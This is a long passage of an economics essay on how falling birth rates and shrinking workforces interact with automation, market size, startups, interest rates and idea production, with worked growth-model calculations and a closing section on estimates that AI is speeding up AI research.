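*Demographic Structure and Macroeconomic Trends* (Aksoy, Basso and colleagues, 2019) followed OECD countries from 1970 to 2014. According to Smith, it links low fertility and slow population growth to slower economic growth. Acemoglu and colleagues respond only in general terms, saying that such studies cover shorter periods and do not focus on differences in birth rates. The period's length could matter, because in their own results the gains keep growing for decades.

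Li and Zhang's study of China's one-child policy also links lower birth rates to faster growth. The policy applied only to the Han majority, and provinces with more Han residents grew faster between 1978 and 1998. But China has few provinces, and twenty years is too short to show what happened when the smaller generations grew up.

### A birth rate outside the data

Even if the study is right about the past, its findings may not hold at today's birth rates, which are much lower than almost anything in its data. After a century, a fertility rate of 0.75 leaves 3.5 per cent of a population, while a rate of 1.56 leaves 40 per cent, according to a comparison by Fernández-Villaverde that Smith quotes against the study. Acemoglu and his co-authors fit a straight line, which assumes that each one-point fall in the birth rate has the same effect wherever it starts. Their data cover workforces that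 grew more slowly than others or shrank gently, but nothing like a workforce that halves in a few decades.

South Korea's population aged 20 to 64 is projected to fall 46 per cent by 2060, or about 62 log points. By the same calculation as before, the direct loss of output is 0.6 × 62, or about 37 log points, nearly four times the 9.6 that a one-point difference in birth rates produced. MIT reports that China's working-age population could fall from a peak of 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100. If nothing else changed, that decline would roughly halve output.

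Fernández-Villaverde told the Works in Progress podcast that low fertility is bad mainly at rates like South Korea's 0.7 or Italy's 1.2, where the population falls very fast without large-scale immigration. His and Norrick's best guess is that fertility will recover only slightly, staying near 1 in East Asia and about 1.2 in Latin America, though they add that AI could change this.

Smith reads Hayashi's results as evidence that countries above replacement fertility gain from fewer births and countries below it lose. Acemoglu and colleagues found that their own result held in the countries Hayashi classes as past the demographic transition. A birth rate one point lower was still associated with GDP per adult 21 log points higher over 25 years, with a standard error of 10. This is a good answer to the claim that the gain stops once a country is rich and old, but a poor one to Fernández-Villaverde,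 because the test uses birth rates from 1950 and 1975, when no country was close to 0.75.

The four economists accept much of this. They warn that China and other countries will age and shrink faster than any country in their data, and that technology and investment may respond differently in future. Longer and healthier lives could help in ways not seen in the past.

### What the record can say about AI

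The study compares countries over the same years, so it measures only how much better or worse countries with low birth rates did than others. A technology that raised output by 10 per cent in every country would not change its estimates. The study therefore cannot show how much AI will add to output, only whether countries short of young workers tend to gain more from new technology than other countries do.

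Adding the offset that accompanied falling birth rates to a forecast of AI's gains would count some of the same technology twice. If Japan automates faster than the United States because it has fewer young workers, and does so with AI, both figures include the faster adoption. The 15 log points of TFP that went with a lower birth rate amount to about 0.5 points a year, close to what AI adds in the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues. A country where AI is the main labour-saving technology might gain only about half a point a year from the two combined.

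The data also stop in 2019, before firms had generative AI. The machines of the previous fifty years mostly replaced young people in manual work such as factory jobs, so they could do the work that was short of people. AI agents are best at office work, so they could do the same in a country short of graduates. This might happen faster, since a firm can start using software within weeks but needs years to build an automated factory. In a country short of carers and builders, the shortage would first have to lead to better robots.

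Even where the old pattern repeats, the gain in output per adult comes slowly. In the country data, it built up over forty years after the smaller generation started work. Governments in countries whose workforces are already shrinking would have to pay for pensions and care during most of that time.

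## Market size, the cost of research and the incentive to invest

A shortage of workers gives firms a reason to buy machines, but fewer workers also means fewer customers. Smith makes this objection to Acemoglu and his co-authors, arguing that firms invest in robots and AI because they expect someone to buy what the machines produce. He suspects that immigration barely changes wages because immigrants are customers as well as workers.

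The market-size effect is the stronger incentive to develop a product when people will spend more on it. The blog post *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy* traces the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise, and to the economist Jacob Schmookler, who applied it to invention in 1966. In a country with a shrinking population, this effect works against the labour scarcity that speeds up automation.

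### Spreading the cost of research

A new product costs about the same to develop however many people buy it. Spreading that cost over all the units sold is called R&D amortisation. If a medicine costs $1 billion to develop, that is $100 per buyer with 10 million buyers and $125 with 8 million. If each buyer will pay at most $110 more than the medicine costs to make, a company will develop it for the larger market but not for the smaller one.

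Investors also care whether a market is growing. If a product's profit changes at a steady rate for ever, then

value today = first-year profit ÷ (discount rate − market growth)

The discount rate is the yearly return the investor could earn on an equally risky investment. Suppose the product earns $100 million in its first year and the discount rate is 10 per cent.

| Market growth per year | Value of the project |
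|---|---|
| +1% | $1,111 million |
| 0 | $1,000 million |
| −1% | $909 million |

The project earns the same in its first year in both markets, but it is worth 18 per cent less in the shrinking one than in the growing one. If it cost $1 billion, it would be worth doing only in the growing market.

Few products earn profits for ever. One that sells for ten years before something better replaces it loses only about 7 per cent of its value when the market shrinks by 1 per cent a year instead of growing by 1 per cent. Railways and water pipes, which last much longer, lose closer to the full 18 per cent. A lower discount rate can also offset the loss. At 8 per cent instead of 10, the project in the shrinking market would again be worth $1,111 million.

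### Fewer buyers who spend more

Firms care about how much people spend, which depends on income as well as the number of buyers. If the 8 million buyers each spend 25 per cent more, they bring in as much revenue as 10 million did. If a country loses 1 per cent of its people a year while income per head rises by 1.5 per cent, its market still grows by about 0.5 per cent a year.

For most products, then, the national market shrinks only if total income does. AI could prevent this by raising output per worker faster than the break-even rate. If it fell short, the smaller market would also slow the development of new products, so the market-size effect amplifies any net gain or loss in income. Demand for some products, such as school textbooks, depends more on the number of people than on their income, because each child needs only one copy.

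The income also has to reach people who will spend it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms whose workers are also their customers. Suppose ten equal firms serve one market, and each can save $10 million a year by automating, but the workers it lays off then spend $12 million a year less on the industry's products. Each firm bears only a tenth of the sales lost to its own layoffs, $1.2 million, so it automates. When all ten automate, each loses $12 million in sales to save $10 million. The paper proposes a tax on automation equal to the lost demand that each firm passes on to its rivals.

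This is less of a worry for a shrinking workforce than for a growing one. A retired worker's pension is the same whether or not the firm replaces them with a machine. The basic version of the model also overstates the loss because it assumes that firms' owners spend nothing on the industry's products. The trap is more likely where AI takes jobs that young office workers would otherwise have had.

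### What drug companies do when their markets change

Medicines are a good test of the market-size effect because each type of drug has users of a fairly predictable age. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American baby boomers over about thirty years. As this generation aged, the market for drugs for the young shrank and the market for drugs for the middle-aged grew, independently of scientific progress.

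A 1 per cent larger potential market was associated with about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs and 4 to 6 per cent more drugs with a new active ingredient. These responses are so large because actual sales changed about four times as much as potential market size, which is calculated from the number and income of people in each age group. The number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to actual sales.

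Later work found a much weaker response. In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) used newer data and methods and estimated that a 1 per cent larger market brings 0.23 per cent more new drugs. A 20 per cent smaller market would then bring about 5 per cent fewer new drugs, compared with 20 per cent fewer if the response were proportional. They also estimated that it takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to bring one more new drug. About half of a drug's revenue goes on making and distributing it, which leaves $1.25 billion. Accounting studies put the cost of inventing a drug slightly lower, at $0.8–1 billion. The similarity of these figures is a reason to trust the lower estimate of the response to market size.

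Acemoglu and Linn compared drug categories with one another, so their result does not establish that faster population growth increases innovation overall, although Smith cites it as evidence for this. A company can move chemists from acne drugs to heart disease drugs without cutting its research. An ageing country may get fewer new medicines for the young and more for dementia.

The findings on timing are more worrying for shrinking countries. Drug research responds to market changes expected 10 to 20 years ahead, so companies can cut research on products for young adults within a few years of a fall in births, long before employers run short of young workers.

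Ageing may also weaken demand for new products even when the number of buyers does not fall. Lehr (2023) studied workforce ageing in the foreign markets that buy a country's exports. Ageing abroad does not make inventors at home any older, so it can affect their work only through demand. Innovation was lower where export markets were ageing, but there was no such link with ageing in the countries that supplied imports. Lehr's explanation is that fewer older workers adopt a new technology because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning it. This matters for AI because many AI products are tools that workers have to learn to use.

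### How small is too small

The theory of growth includes a more extreme possibility, that a country could be too small to do any research. In a 1990 model that later growth theory built on, the economist Paul Romer divided trained people between producing goods and designing new ones. The growth rate is

growth = (δH − Λρ) ÷ (σΛ + 1)

- H is the stock of trained people and δ is how productive they are in research.
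- ρ is how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later.
- σ is how much they dislike uneven consumption over time.
- Λ depends on how income is divided, and equals 1 if trained people earn 24 per cent of it, other workers 36 per cent and the owners of capital 40 per cent.

With ρ at 0.03, σ at 2 and δH at 0.09, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year. If it loses a fifth of its trained people, growth falls to 1.4 per cent. If it loses two-thirds of them, growth stops, because everyone who remains is worth more in production than in research.

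The number of other workers has no effect in the model because two influences cancel out. More of these workers would raise the profit from a new design (the market-size effect), but would also raise what trained people can earn in production. Romer warned that the exact cancellation is an accident of the equations he chose. In a companion article, Romer (1990) showed that having more workers slows technical change if capital replaces workers and managers together more easily than workers and managers replace each other. Economic theory therefore cannot determine whether scarcity or market size matters more.

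The minimum applies to all the trained people a country can trade with, so a small country in an open world is in less danger than a large closed one. Romer gives evidence from the nineteenth-century United States, where the historian Kenneth Sokoloff found that patenting rose sharply in counties after a canal or dredged river connected them to wider markets. The larger markets raised patenting without a change in population. However, growth has not accelerated in step with the number of researchers, and later economists dropped Romer's assumption that a larger economy grows permanently faster.

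### Products for the world and services for a town

Drugs, films and chip designs sell worldwide, so a fall in South Korea's population barely affects the reward for developing them. Demand for a bus route, a hospital or a Korean-language textbook depends on how many people live there or speak the language.

Ogawa and Mori (2026), in *How an Economy Shrinks in Space*, studied 448 Japanese cities from 2009 to 2021. Every industry present in Japan in 2009 still existed there in 2021, but small cities lost whole industries because each one needs a local market with a minimum number of residents.

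| Industry | Approximate population a city needs |
|---|---|
| Cardiovascular surgery | 10 million |
| Television production | 1 million |
| Lawyers, wedding halls | 50,000 |
| General physicians, bakeries, funeral services | 30,000 |

Many everyday industries have similar thresholds, so a small city that loses a tenth of its people can fall below several at once, while a large city loses a single specialised industry. In cities of 10,000 to 30,000 people, 26 per cent of the industries that disappeared left no related industry where their workers could look for a job, compared with 1 per cent in cities of more than a million. Ogawa and Mori conclude that subsidising employment will not bring back an industry in a city that is below its threshold, because "the binding constraint is market size, not the cost of labor". They do not separate the effect of population decline from that of factory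 closures and high-speed trains, which had already moved jobs out of small cities.

The people who stay behind, many of them old, lose their doctor, but the national loss is smaller than the local one because the industries move to larger cities and many young workers follow. Net migration of people in their twenties to the Tokyo area rose from about 62,000 in 2010 to more than 110,000 a year in 2023–25. Higher-paid industries concentrate in large cities, so some of these movers probably produce more than they did at home.

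AI could lower some of the thresholds. Suppose a clinic has fixed costs of $300,000 a year and earns $10 a year from each resident of its town after the cost of treating them. It needs 30,000 residents to break even. If software handled its bookings, billing and records and cut the fixed costs by a third, it would need only 20,000. AI has less scope to cut the cost of pipes and roads. If a water network costs $50 million a year to maintain, each household pays $500 when 100,000 households share the cost and $625 when 80,000 do, because the pipes still have to reach every street.

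Small-language products are in between. AI translation cuts the cost of a Finnish edition or a Korean voice-over, so publishers may now find such products worth making for a few million people. A textbook on Finnish law is different because its fixed cost lies in the research, and no buyers abroad will help cover it.

### Cheaper research and expensive models

AI also changes the fixed cost. If it cut the cost of developing the medicine by a fifth, from $1 billion to $800 million, the cost per buyer would be $100 with 8 million buyers, the same as with 10 million buyers at the original cost. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models inventions that combine ideas from different fields. In the model, as AI automates more research tasks, discoveries come faster and research costs less, so more firms have reason to take it up. The model also accounts for rivals improving on products sooner, which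 gives those products less time to earn back their cost.

AI that makes research cheaper is expensive to develop. If a leading model cost $10 billion to build, its developer would have to recover $10 from each of a billion users. A country of 50 million people that built its own would have to recover $200 from each person. Developers of leading models therefore depend on world demand. But each country has to pay alone to adapt a model to its hospitals, courts and tax system, so national demand matters for that work.

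### Fewer new firms

New firms bring many new products to market, and slower growth of the workforce has made them rarer. In the United States, the startup rate, meaning new employers as a share of all employers, fell from 13 per cent in 1979 to about 10 per cent in 2007. Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin (2024), in *Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit*, attribute roughly half of the fall to slower growth in the supply of labour. In their model, existing firms hire about as many people as before at the going wage, so new firms have to employ the extra workers. If the number of firms per worker stays constant,

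startup rate = (labour growth + exit rate) ÷ (1 + labour growth)

If the exit rate, the share of firms that close each year, is 9 per cent, the startup rate is 10.8 per cent when the workforce grows by 2 per cent a year, 9 per cent when it is constant and 8.1 per cent when it shrinks by 1 per cent. The startup rate eventually falls further, because young firms close more often than old ones, so when there are fewer young firms, fewer firms close and need replacing.

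To test this, Karahan and colleagues compared US states, using only the differences in labour growth that they could predict from birth rates twenty years earlier or from old patterns of migration. A one-percentage-point slowdown in labour growth reduced a state's startup rate by 1.19 points, close to the 1.10 that their model predicts. Firms' growth and survival rates at each age hardly changed, which counts against explanations such as rising costs for new businesses.

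By the same logic, AI is unlikely to reverse the fall in the startup rate permanently. If AI let two people start a company that used to need six, the startup rate would rise while the economy adjusted to having more firms per worker. After that, it would again depend on labour force growth and the exit rate.

A fall in the number of startups harms living standards only if it slows productivity growth. Peters and Walsh (2021), in *Population Growth and Firm Dynamics*, estimated this effect with a model fitted to data on American firms. They compared the economy of 1980, when the labour force was growing by 2 per cent a year, with the economy that would result in the long run if it grew by 0.24 per cent a year, the official projection for the years after 2050.

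| | Labour force grows 2% a year | Labour force grows 0.24% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Startup rate | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| Employees per firm | 20 | 37 |
| Products that a rival replaces each year | 19.6% | 17.0% |
| Number of products per person (first column = 1) | 1 | 1.21 |
| Growth of income per head | 2.0% | 1.6% |

In this model, the number of products grows only as fast as the population in the long run. If it grew faster, sales of each product would fall until nobody could profit from a new one. Slower population growth therefore means fewer new products, which are a source of growth in income per head.

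For the first decade or two, however, growth is higher than it would otherwise have been. The owner of a product faces a smaller risk that a rival will replace it, so the product is worth more. With an interest rate of 10 per cent, a product that earns $100 million a year is worth $338 million if the yearly risk of replacement is 19.6 per cent and $370 million if it is 17 per cent. Developers respond by creating more products until competition brings profits down again. The simple formula, which leaves out how rivals behave, gives an 18 per cent loss instead.

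Losing 0.4 percentage points of long-run growth in income per head is equivalent to losing about 0.24 points of TFP growth, more than twice what CBO expects AI to add each year over the coming decade. If the same relationship held for a workforce shrinking by 1 per cent a year, growth would fall to about 1.4 per cent. The fall in startups has been observed, but the fall in growth is a model result that depends on the model's details. When existing firms can also choose how much effort to put into improving their own products, long-run growth falls to 1.2 per cent instead of 1.6. The version Peters and Walsh published in 2026 still links lower population growth to fewer new firms, more concentrated markets and slower growth.

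An economist comparing countries over twenty years could mistake the early gain for an effect of labor scarcity, crediting automation for faster growth where birth rates had fallen. But the early gain only partly explains the data of Acemoglu and his co-authors. Their gains were still growing after forty years, by which time growth in the model of Peters and Walsh is below its old rate.

### The return on capital

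The return on capital is what an extra dollar of machines, buildings or software earns in a year. When workers are scarce, each machine has fewer people to run it. Suppose $100 of capital produces $33 of output a year, its owners receive 40 per cent of that output, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out. The return is 0.4 × 33 − 5, or 8.2 per cent. If the workforce shrinks by a tenth and nothing else changes, output falls by about 6 per cent and the return drops to 7.4 per cent.

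Longer retirements push the return down further, because people save more for them. If savings earn no interest, a person who works for 40 years and wants to spend the same amount every year of adult life has to save 27 per cent of their pay for a 15-year retirement and 38 per cent for a 25-year one. More savings are then available to fund fewer profitable projects.

AI has the opposite effect by creating projects worth funding. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) combines both effects in one model and treats AI as a type of capital separate from ordinary machines and buildings. The table shows how the economy responds to two changes of 1 per cent each.

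| Change from the starting point | AI becomes more productive | Retired people live longer |
|---|---|---|
| Return on AI capital | +0.43% | −0.11% |
| Real interest rate | +0.08% | −0.2% |
| Output | +0.11% at once, then fading | up to +0.3% after four or five periods |

On these figures, AI would have to become about 2.5 per cent more productive to cancel the effect of the longer lives on the interest rate. That is a small gain by recent standards. Yango cites an estimate that American AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. The results cannot be scaled up to growth of that size, because the model describes small changes and the return on AI capital falls as the stock grows. If the stock grows by 10 per cent, the return falls by about 4.7 per cent.

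Both changes increase AI capital. The savings of people preparing for long retirements help to pay for data centres, while in the short run AI investment takes funds away from ordinary machines and buildings. Retired people own much of the capital, so in the model they gain most from the higher returns that AI brings and account for most of the rise in consumption. This partly answers the layoff trap, at least for retirees with savings.

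A lower interest rate makes more research worthwhile, because the costs of research come now and the rewards later. Romer considered this one of the most robust results of his model. Yango also assumes a closed economy, which exaggerates the fall in returns for a single ageing country, since its savers can invest in younger countries.

### Secular stagnation and the replies

In 1938 the American economist Alvin Hansen warned that slower population growth would leave too few reasons to invest. If people want to save more than firms want to borrow, even at very low interest rates, spending falls short of what the economy can produce, and workers and machines stand idle. Hansen called this secular stagnation, meaning stagnation that lasts for decades. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea in 2013.

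If a country's capital is worth three years of its output, equipping a workforce that grows by 1 per cent a year takes investment of about 3 per cent of GDP. If the workforce shrinks by 1 per cent a year instead, the country can invest about 3 per cent of GDP less than it would with a stable workforce and still have as much capital per worker. Moving from growth to decline therefore reduces the investment needed by about 6 per cent of GDP, and other spending has to rise by that much to maintain demand. By comparison, private investment in AI in the United States was roughly 1 per cent of GDP in 2025, at about $286 billion according to Yango.

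Hansen's forecast failed because a baby boom and a long post-war expansion followed. Governments can also make up for weak demand by borrowing and spending, and low interest rates make borrowing cheaper. Retired people consume without producing, so once the large generations retire and spend their savings, a country may have more demand than its remaining workers can meet. Widespread secular stagnation would have raised unemployment in Japan, where the working-age population has been shrinking for thirty years. Its unemployment rate has instead been below 3 per cent for most of the past decade, which is a sign of a shortage of workers.

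Firms could also invest to replace workers, and Acemoglu and colleagues found some sign of this where birth rates were low. The strongest remaining case for secular stagnation is that every large country is ageing, so savers have no younger country to invest in, and AI does not create enough new projects.

### Scarcity against market size

A shrinking population can strengthen or weaken the incentive to invent a labour-saving machine, depending on how many firms would buy it and how much it would save each of them. Suppose a country has 1,000 warehouses, and a machine can replace two packers in each, who earn $40,000 apiece. Then the population falls, 200 warehouses close, and the shortage of workers raises pay by 10 per cent.

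| Yearly cost of running the machine | Saving per warehouse, before and after | Saving in the whole country, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $20,000 → $28,000 | $20.0 million → $22.4 million |
| $20,000 | $60,000 → $68,000 | $60.0 million → $54.4 million |

The scarcity effect is larger than the market size effect for the expensive machine, because a modest rise in pay makes a barely worthwhile purchase much more attractive. It is smaller for the cheap machine, which warehouses would have bought anyway. In this example the two effects are equal when the machine costs $48,000 a year to run. As AI gets cheaper, more of its uses will resemble the cheap machine, so a shortage of workers will do less to encourage AI development and the number of customers will matter more.

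Labour scarcity also matters more when the machine already exists, because its invention no longer has to be funded by sales in a smaller market. A country that shrinks while others grow benefits from this, since customers elsewhere pay for most of the research. The countries that Acemoglu and his co-authors studied all benefited to some degree, because the world's population more than tripled between 1950 and 2020. The results may therefore be too optimistic for a time when most countries shrink together. Once the world's population has peaked, the world market can grow only if incomes rise.

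In small towns, the market-size effect already outweighs the effect of labor shortages. A care home in a Japanese town of 20,000 may be badly short of staff and eager to buy a care robot that a foreign company has developed for the world market. If the town keeps shrinking, the home may close for lack of residents before the robot arrives.

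## Fewer people, fewer ideas, and AI as a researcher

A smaller market reduces the reward for inventing something. A smaller population also has fewer people to invent things, and in many growth models this is the most harmful long-run effect of low birth rates.

### Why one idea can serve everyone

Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A dentist can treat only one patient at a time, but every factory in the world can use the same vaccine formula at once.

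Living standards are linked to the number of people because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't reduce its value to others. Suppose each person in a country produces $40,000 a year. If the population and its machines both double, output doubles and each person still produces $40,000. But twice as many people also find more ideas. If the extra ideas make everyone 5 per cent more productive, each person produces $42,000.

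Ideas also cross borders. Charles Jones (2022) therefore argues in *The End of Economic Growth* that a country's living standards depend in the long run on the combined population of the countries that create ideas, and perhaps eventually on the world's population. South Korea could lose half its researchers and still use what the rest of the world discovers. World population is still growing, and the share of people who do research can rise even after population peaks, so any shortage of ideas would come later than the shortage of workers.

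Most of the historical evidence comes from the economist Michael Kremer. *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy* recounts his finding that larger populations had faster technological change over the very long run. But better technology also feeds more people, so the influence runs both ways. Isolated places make it a little easier to separate the two effects. Jones cites Kremer's observation that Tasmania lost some of its technology over thousands of years, and that the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such losses of knowledge mattered little for the world as a whole.

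### How growth runs out

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked what happens in standard growth models if the population keeps falling. In his simpler model, people find ideas in the course of their ordinary work:

output = A^σ × N

growth rate of A = α × N

Here A is the stock of knowledge, N is the number of people, σ measures how much knowledge raises output, and α measures how good people are at finding ideas. With a constant population, income per person grows at a constant rate for ever. If the population falls at a rate η, income per person levels off at

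final income = today's income × e^(g ÷ η)

where g is today's growth rate of income per person and e is about 2.718.

Suppose income grows by 1 per cent this year and the population falls by 1 per cent a year. With 1 per cent fewer people to find ideas, income grows by 0.99 per cent next year, then by 0.98 per cent, and so on. All future growth adds up to 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100 log points, the same as a century of growth at today's rate, so income levels off at about 2.7 times today's. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

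### When ideas get harder to find

The simpler model assumes that the same number of people always produces the same growth. The record of research suggests otherwise. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, according to *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy*. Jones's other model is semi-endogenous, meaning that long-run growth depends on growth in the number of researchers. It changes one equation:

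growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, an economy that has doubled its productivity needs eight times as many people to keep growing at the same rate. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that twice as many people find fewer than twice as many ideas. Income now levels off at

final income = today's income × (1 + g ÷ (γη))^(γ ÷ λ)

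where γ = λσ ÷ β. Jones takes his values from case studies of research by Bloom and colleagues. With σ = 1, λ = 1 and β = 3, γ is one-third. At 1 per cent growth and 1 per cent population decline, the bracket is 1 + 3, and its cube root is 1.59, so income never rises more than about 60 per cent above today's. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2, the ceiling is about 90 per cent above today's.

Jones also calculated that knowledge takes 85 to 133 years to rise halfway to its final level when ideas get harder to find, and about 250 years in the simpler model. These times correspond to a population that falls by 0.5 per cent a year. At 1 per cent a year, the rate he used for the income ceilings, the same equations give much shorter times.

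| | Ideas stay as easy to find | β = 2, λ = 0.75 | β = 3, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final income, population falling 1% a year | 2.7 times today's | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Half-life | 97 years | 73 years | 49 years |
| Final income, population falling 0.5% a year | 7.4 times today's | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Half-life | 252 years | 133 years | 86 years |

In both models, income rises without limit if the population stays constant. If ideas get harder to find, income growth slows towards zero, but income keeps rising.

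The loss builds up slowly. With β = 3, income per person after thirty years is 24 per cent higher if the population stays constant and 21 per cent higher if it falls by 1 per cent a year, a gap of about 2 per cent. In the simpler model the gap is 4 per cent. Over those thirty years the country loses 26 per cent of its workers. The slower growth of ideas is therefore a small part of the problem until after 2050, but it becomes the main part over a century or more, when the economy has had time to adjust to everything else.

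### Objections to the model

Jones thinks better education could make up for having fewer people only in a special and unlikely case. Sixteen years of schooling would have to teach each generation proportionally more than the last, without end, and surveys of individual workers do not show returns to schooling rising like that. More machines per person would not help for long either, because capital per person rises indefinitely only if the population falls faster than machines and buildings wear out. Jones estimates that they wear out at 3 to 5 per cent a year or more, while population falls by perhaps 1 per cent a year or less. South Korea could come close to being an exception, because a country with a fertility rate of 0.75 would eventually shrink by more than 3 per cent a year.

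Bradshaw and McDermott (2025), in *No evidence ageing or declining populations compromise socio-economic performance of countries*, argue from national data that prosperity depends more on investment in education, skills and technology than on the number of people. This is a fair challenge to the expectation that a shrinking country will become poor within a few decades. It is a weak test of Jones's argument, however, because shrinking countries use ideas from growing ones, so comparing countries cannot show what a fall in world population would do.

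The argument also applies to populations that settle at a lower level instead of disappearing. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* cites work by Eden and Kuruc suggesting that a smaller stable world population would probably have lower income per head than a larger one, because it would have fewer innovators.

### The Expanding Cosmos and the danger of delay

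Jones then let people in the model choose how many children to have by dividing their time between work and raising children. They value having descendants but ignore the ideas that their children will give to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for their own descendants. He set the model's parameters so that the population falls by 0.5 per cent a year and people spend one-eighth of their time raising and educating children.

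If people took future ideas into account, the economy could reach what Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos, where population and income per person both grow for ever. With his numbers, the population grows by 1.16 per cent a year. Income per person grows at that rate multiplied by γ, here 0.375, which is 0.43 per cent a year.

Waiting too long to raise fertility can make this outcome impossible. As the population falls and knowledge accumulates, each additional child adds less and less to a stock of ideas that is already huge relative to the number of people. Eventually the extra ideas no longer justify having more children than parents would choose. In Jones's calculation, this happens when TFP growth drops below about 0.1 per cent a year. After that, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet.

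Jones's equations imply that an economy with TFP growth of 1 per cent and a population falling by 0.5 per cent a year would take about 240 years to reach the deadline, by which time about 30 per cent of its people would remain. In the Expanding Cosmos, parents would spend 46 per cent of their time on children instead of 12.5 per cent. The population would grow by 1.16 per cent a year and double every sixty years, which no planet could sustain for ever. Jones notes that the "optimal" number of people depends on how one counts the welfare of those who would otherwise never exist, a question on which economists disagree.

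### Adding machines to research

In all these models, growth depends on people only because people produce ideas. *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy* calls AI that does research "digital pronatalism", a way to add researchers without adding births. Whether this works depends on how well AI can substitute for human researchers.

Suppose the research effort of an economy is

research effort = (human effort)^0.9 × (machine effort)^0.1

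Research effort then grows at about 0.9 times the growth rate of human effort plus 0.1 times the growth rate of machine effort. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, machine effort has to grow by 9 per cent a year to keep research effort constant, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1.

Ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires rising research effort. With β = 3, productivity growth of 1 per cent a year requires research effort to grow by 3 per cent a year. Machine effort then has to grow by (3 + 0.9) ÷ 0.1, or 39 log points a year, which is about 48 per cent. Computing can grow that fast for a while. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year, a gain of 110 log points before counting any new chips, although producing answers more efficiently is not the same as doing more research.

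The exponent of 0.1 can be read as machines' share of research spending. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University shows that a small improvement in research machines speeds up progress in proportion to that share. If a laboratory spends a tenth of its budget on machines, from microscopes to AI models, and they become 1 per cent better at their tasks, progress speeds up by 0.1 per cent. The share can rise as AI takes over more tasks. If it reached half, machine effort would have to grow by only 1 per cent a year to offset the loss of researchers, and by 7 per cent a year to keep productivity growing at 1 per cent.

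The formula above has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough machine effort can always make up for missing people. Benjamin Jones assumes that it is lower, because a research project needs all its steps, and a brilliant analysis is worth little without data to analyse. With an elasticity of 0.5, and human and machine effort both starting at 1, the formula becomes

research effort = 1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ human effort + 0.1 ÷ machine effort)

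Unlimited machine effort now raises research effort by only 11 per cent, to 1 ÷ 0.9 times its original level. If the number of researchers falls by 1 per cent a year, that decline cancels the gain in about ten years. After that, research shrinks as fast as the number of researchers.

Machines help much more when they take over tasks that people used to do. If AI does half of all research tasks at almost no cost, the same researchers can put twice as much effort into each remaining task, and the automated half no longer slows research. With an elasticity of 0.5, research goes four times as fast. The table repeats this calculation for other shares. The last column shows what the results imply in Charles Jones's model with β = 3, λ = 1, growth of 1 per cent and a population falling by 1 per cent a year.

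| Share of research tasks that AI does | Speed of research | Years of 1% decline in researchers offset | Final income, multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 57 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 4 | 138 | 2.4 |
| 75% | 16 | 276 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 100 | 458 | 6.7 |
| All | no limit | – | no limit |

Making research a hundred times faster does not make income a hundred times higher, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. If AI can do only some of the tasks, people have to do the rest, and the falling number of people still puts a ceiling on income. AI removes that ceiling only if it can do every task, or if the share it does keeps rising towards 100%.

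Countries that need to replace workers by 2060 can benefit well before then. If AI took over half of research tasks at once, growth in the model would jump from 1 to 4 per cent a year, then fall back below 1 per cent within thirty years as the easier ideas ran out. By then, income per person would be 32 per cent higher than without AI. Making up for a workforce that shrinks by 1 per cent a year for thirty years takes a 35 per cent increase in output per worker. Automating half of research could therefore roughly offset the loss of workers for a generation, even if AI did nothing else. But the calculation is generous because it assumes that firms everywhere use new ideas immediately and that researchers never duplicate one another's work.

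### AI research on AI

AI companies are the best place to look for automated research, because their work is mostly done on computers and their staff use the newest models first. In August 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. They examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

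The estimate rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

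METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious obstacle to more of it over the next year. If 80 per cent is right, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That matches the second row of the table, in which AI does a quarter of research tasks.

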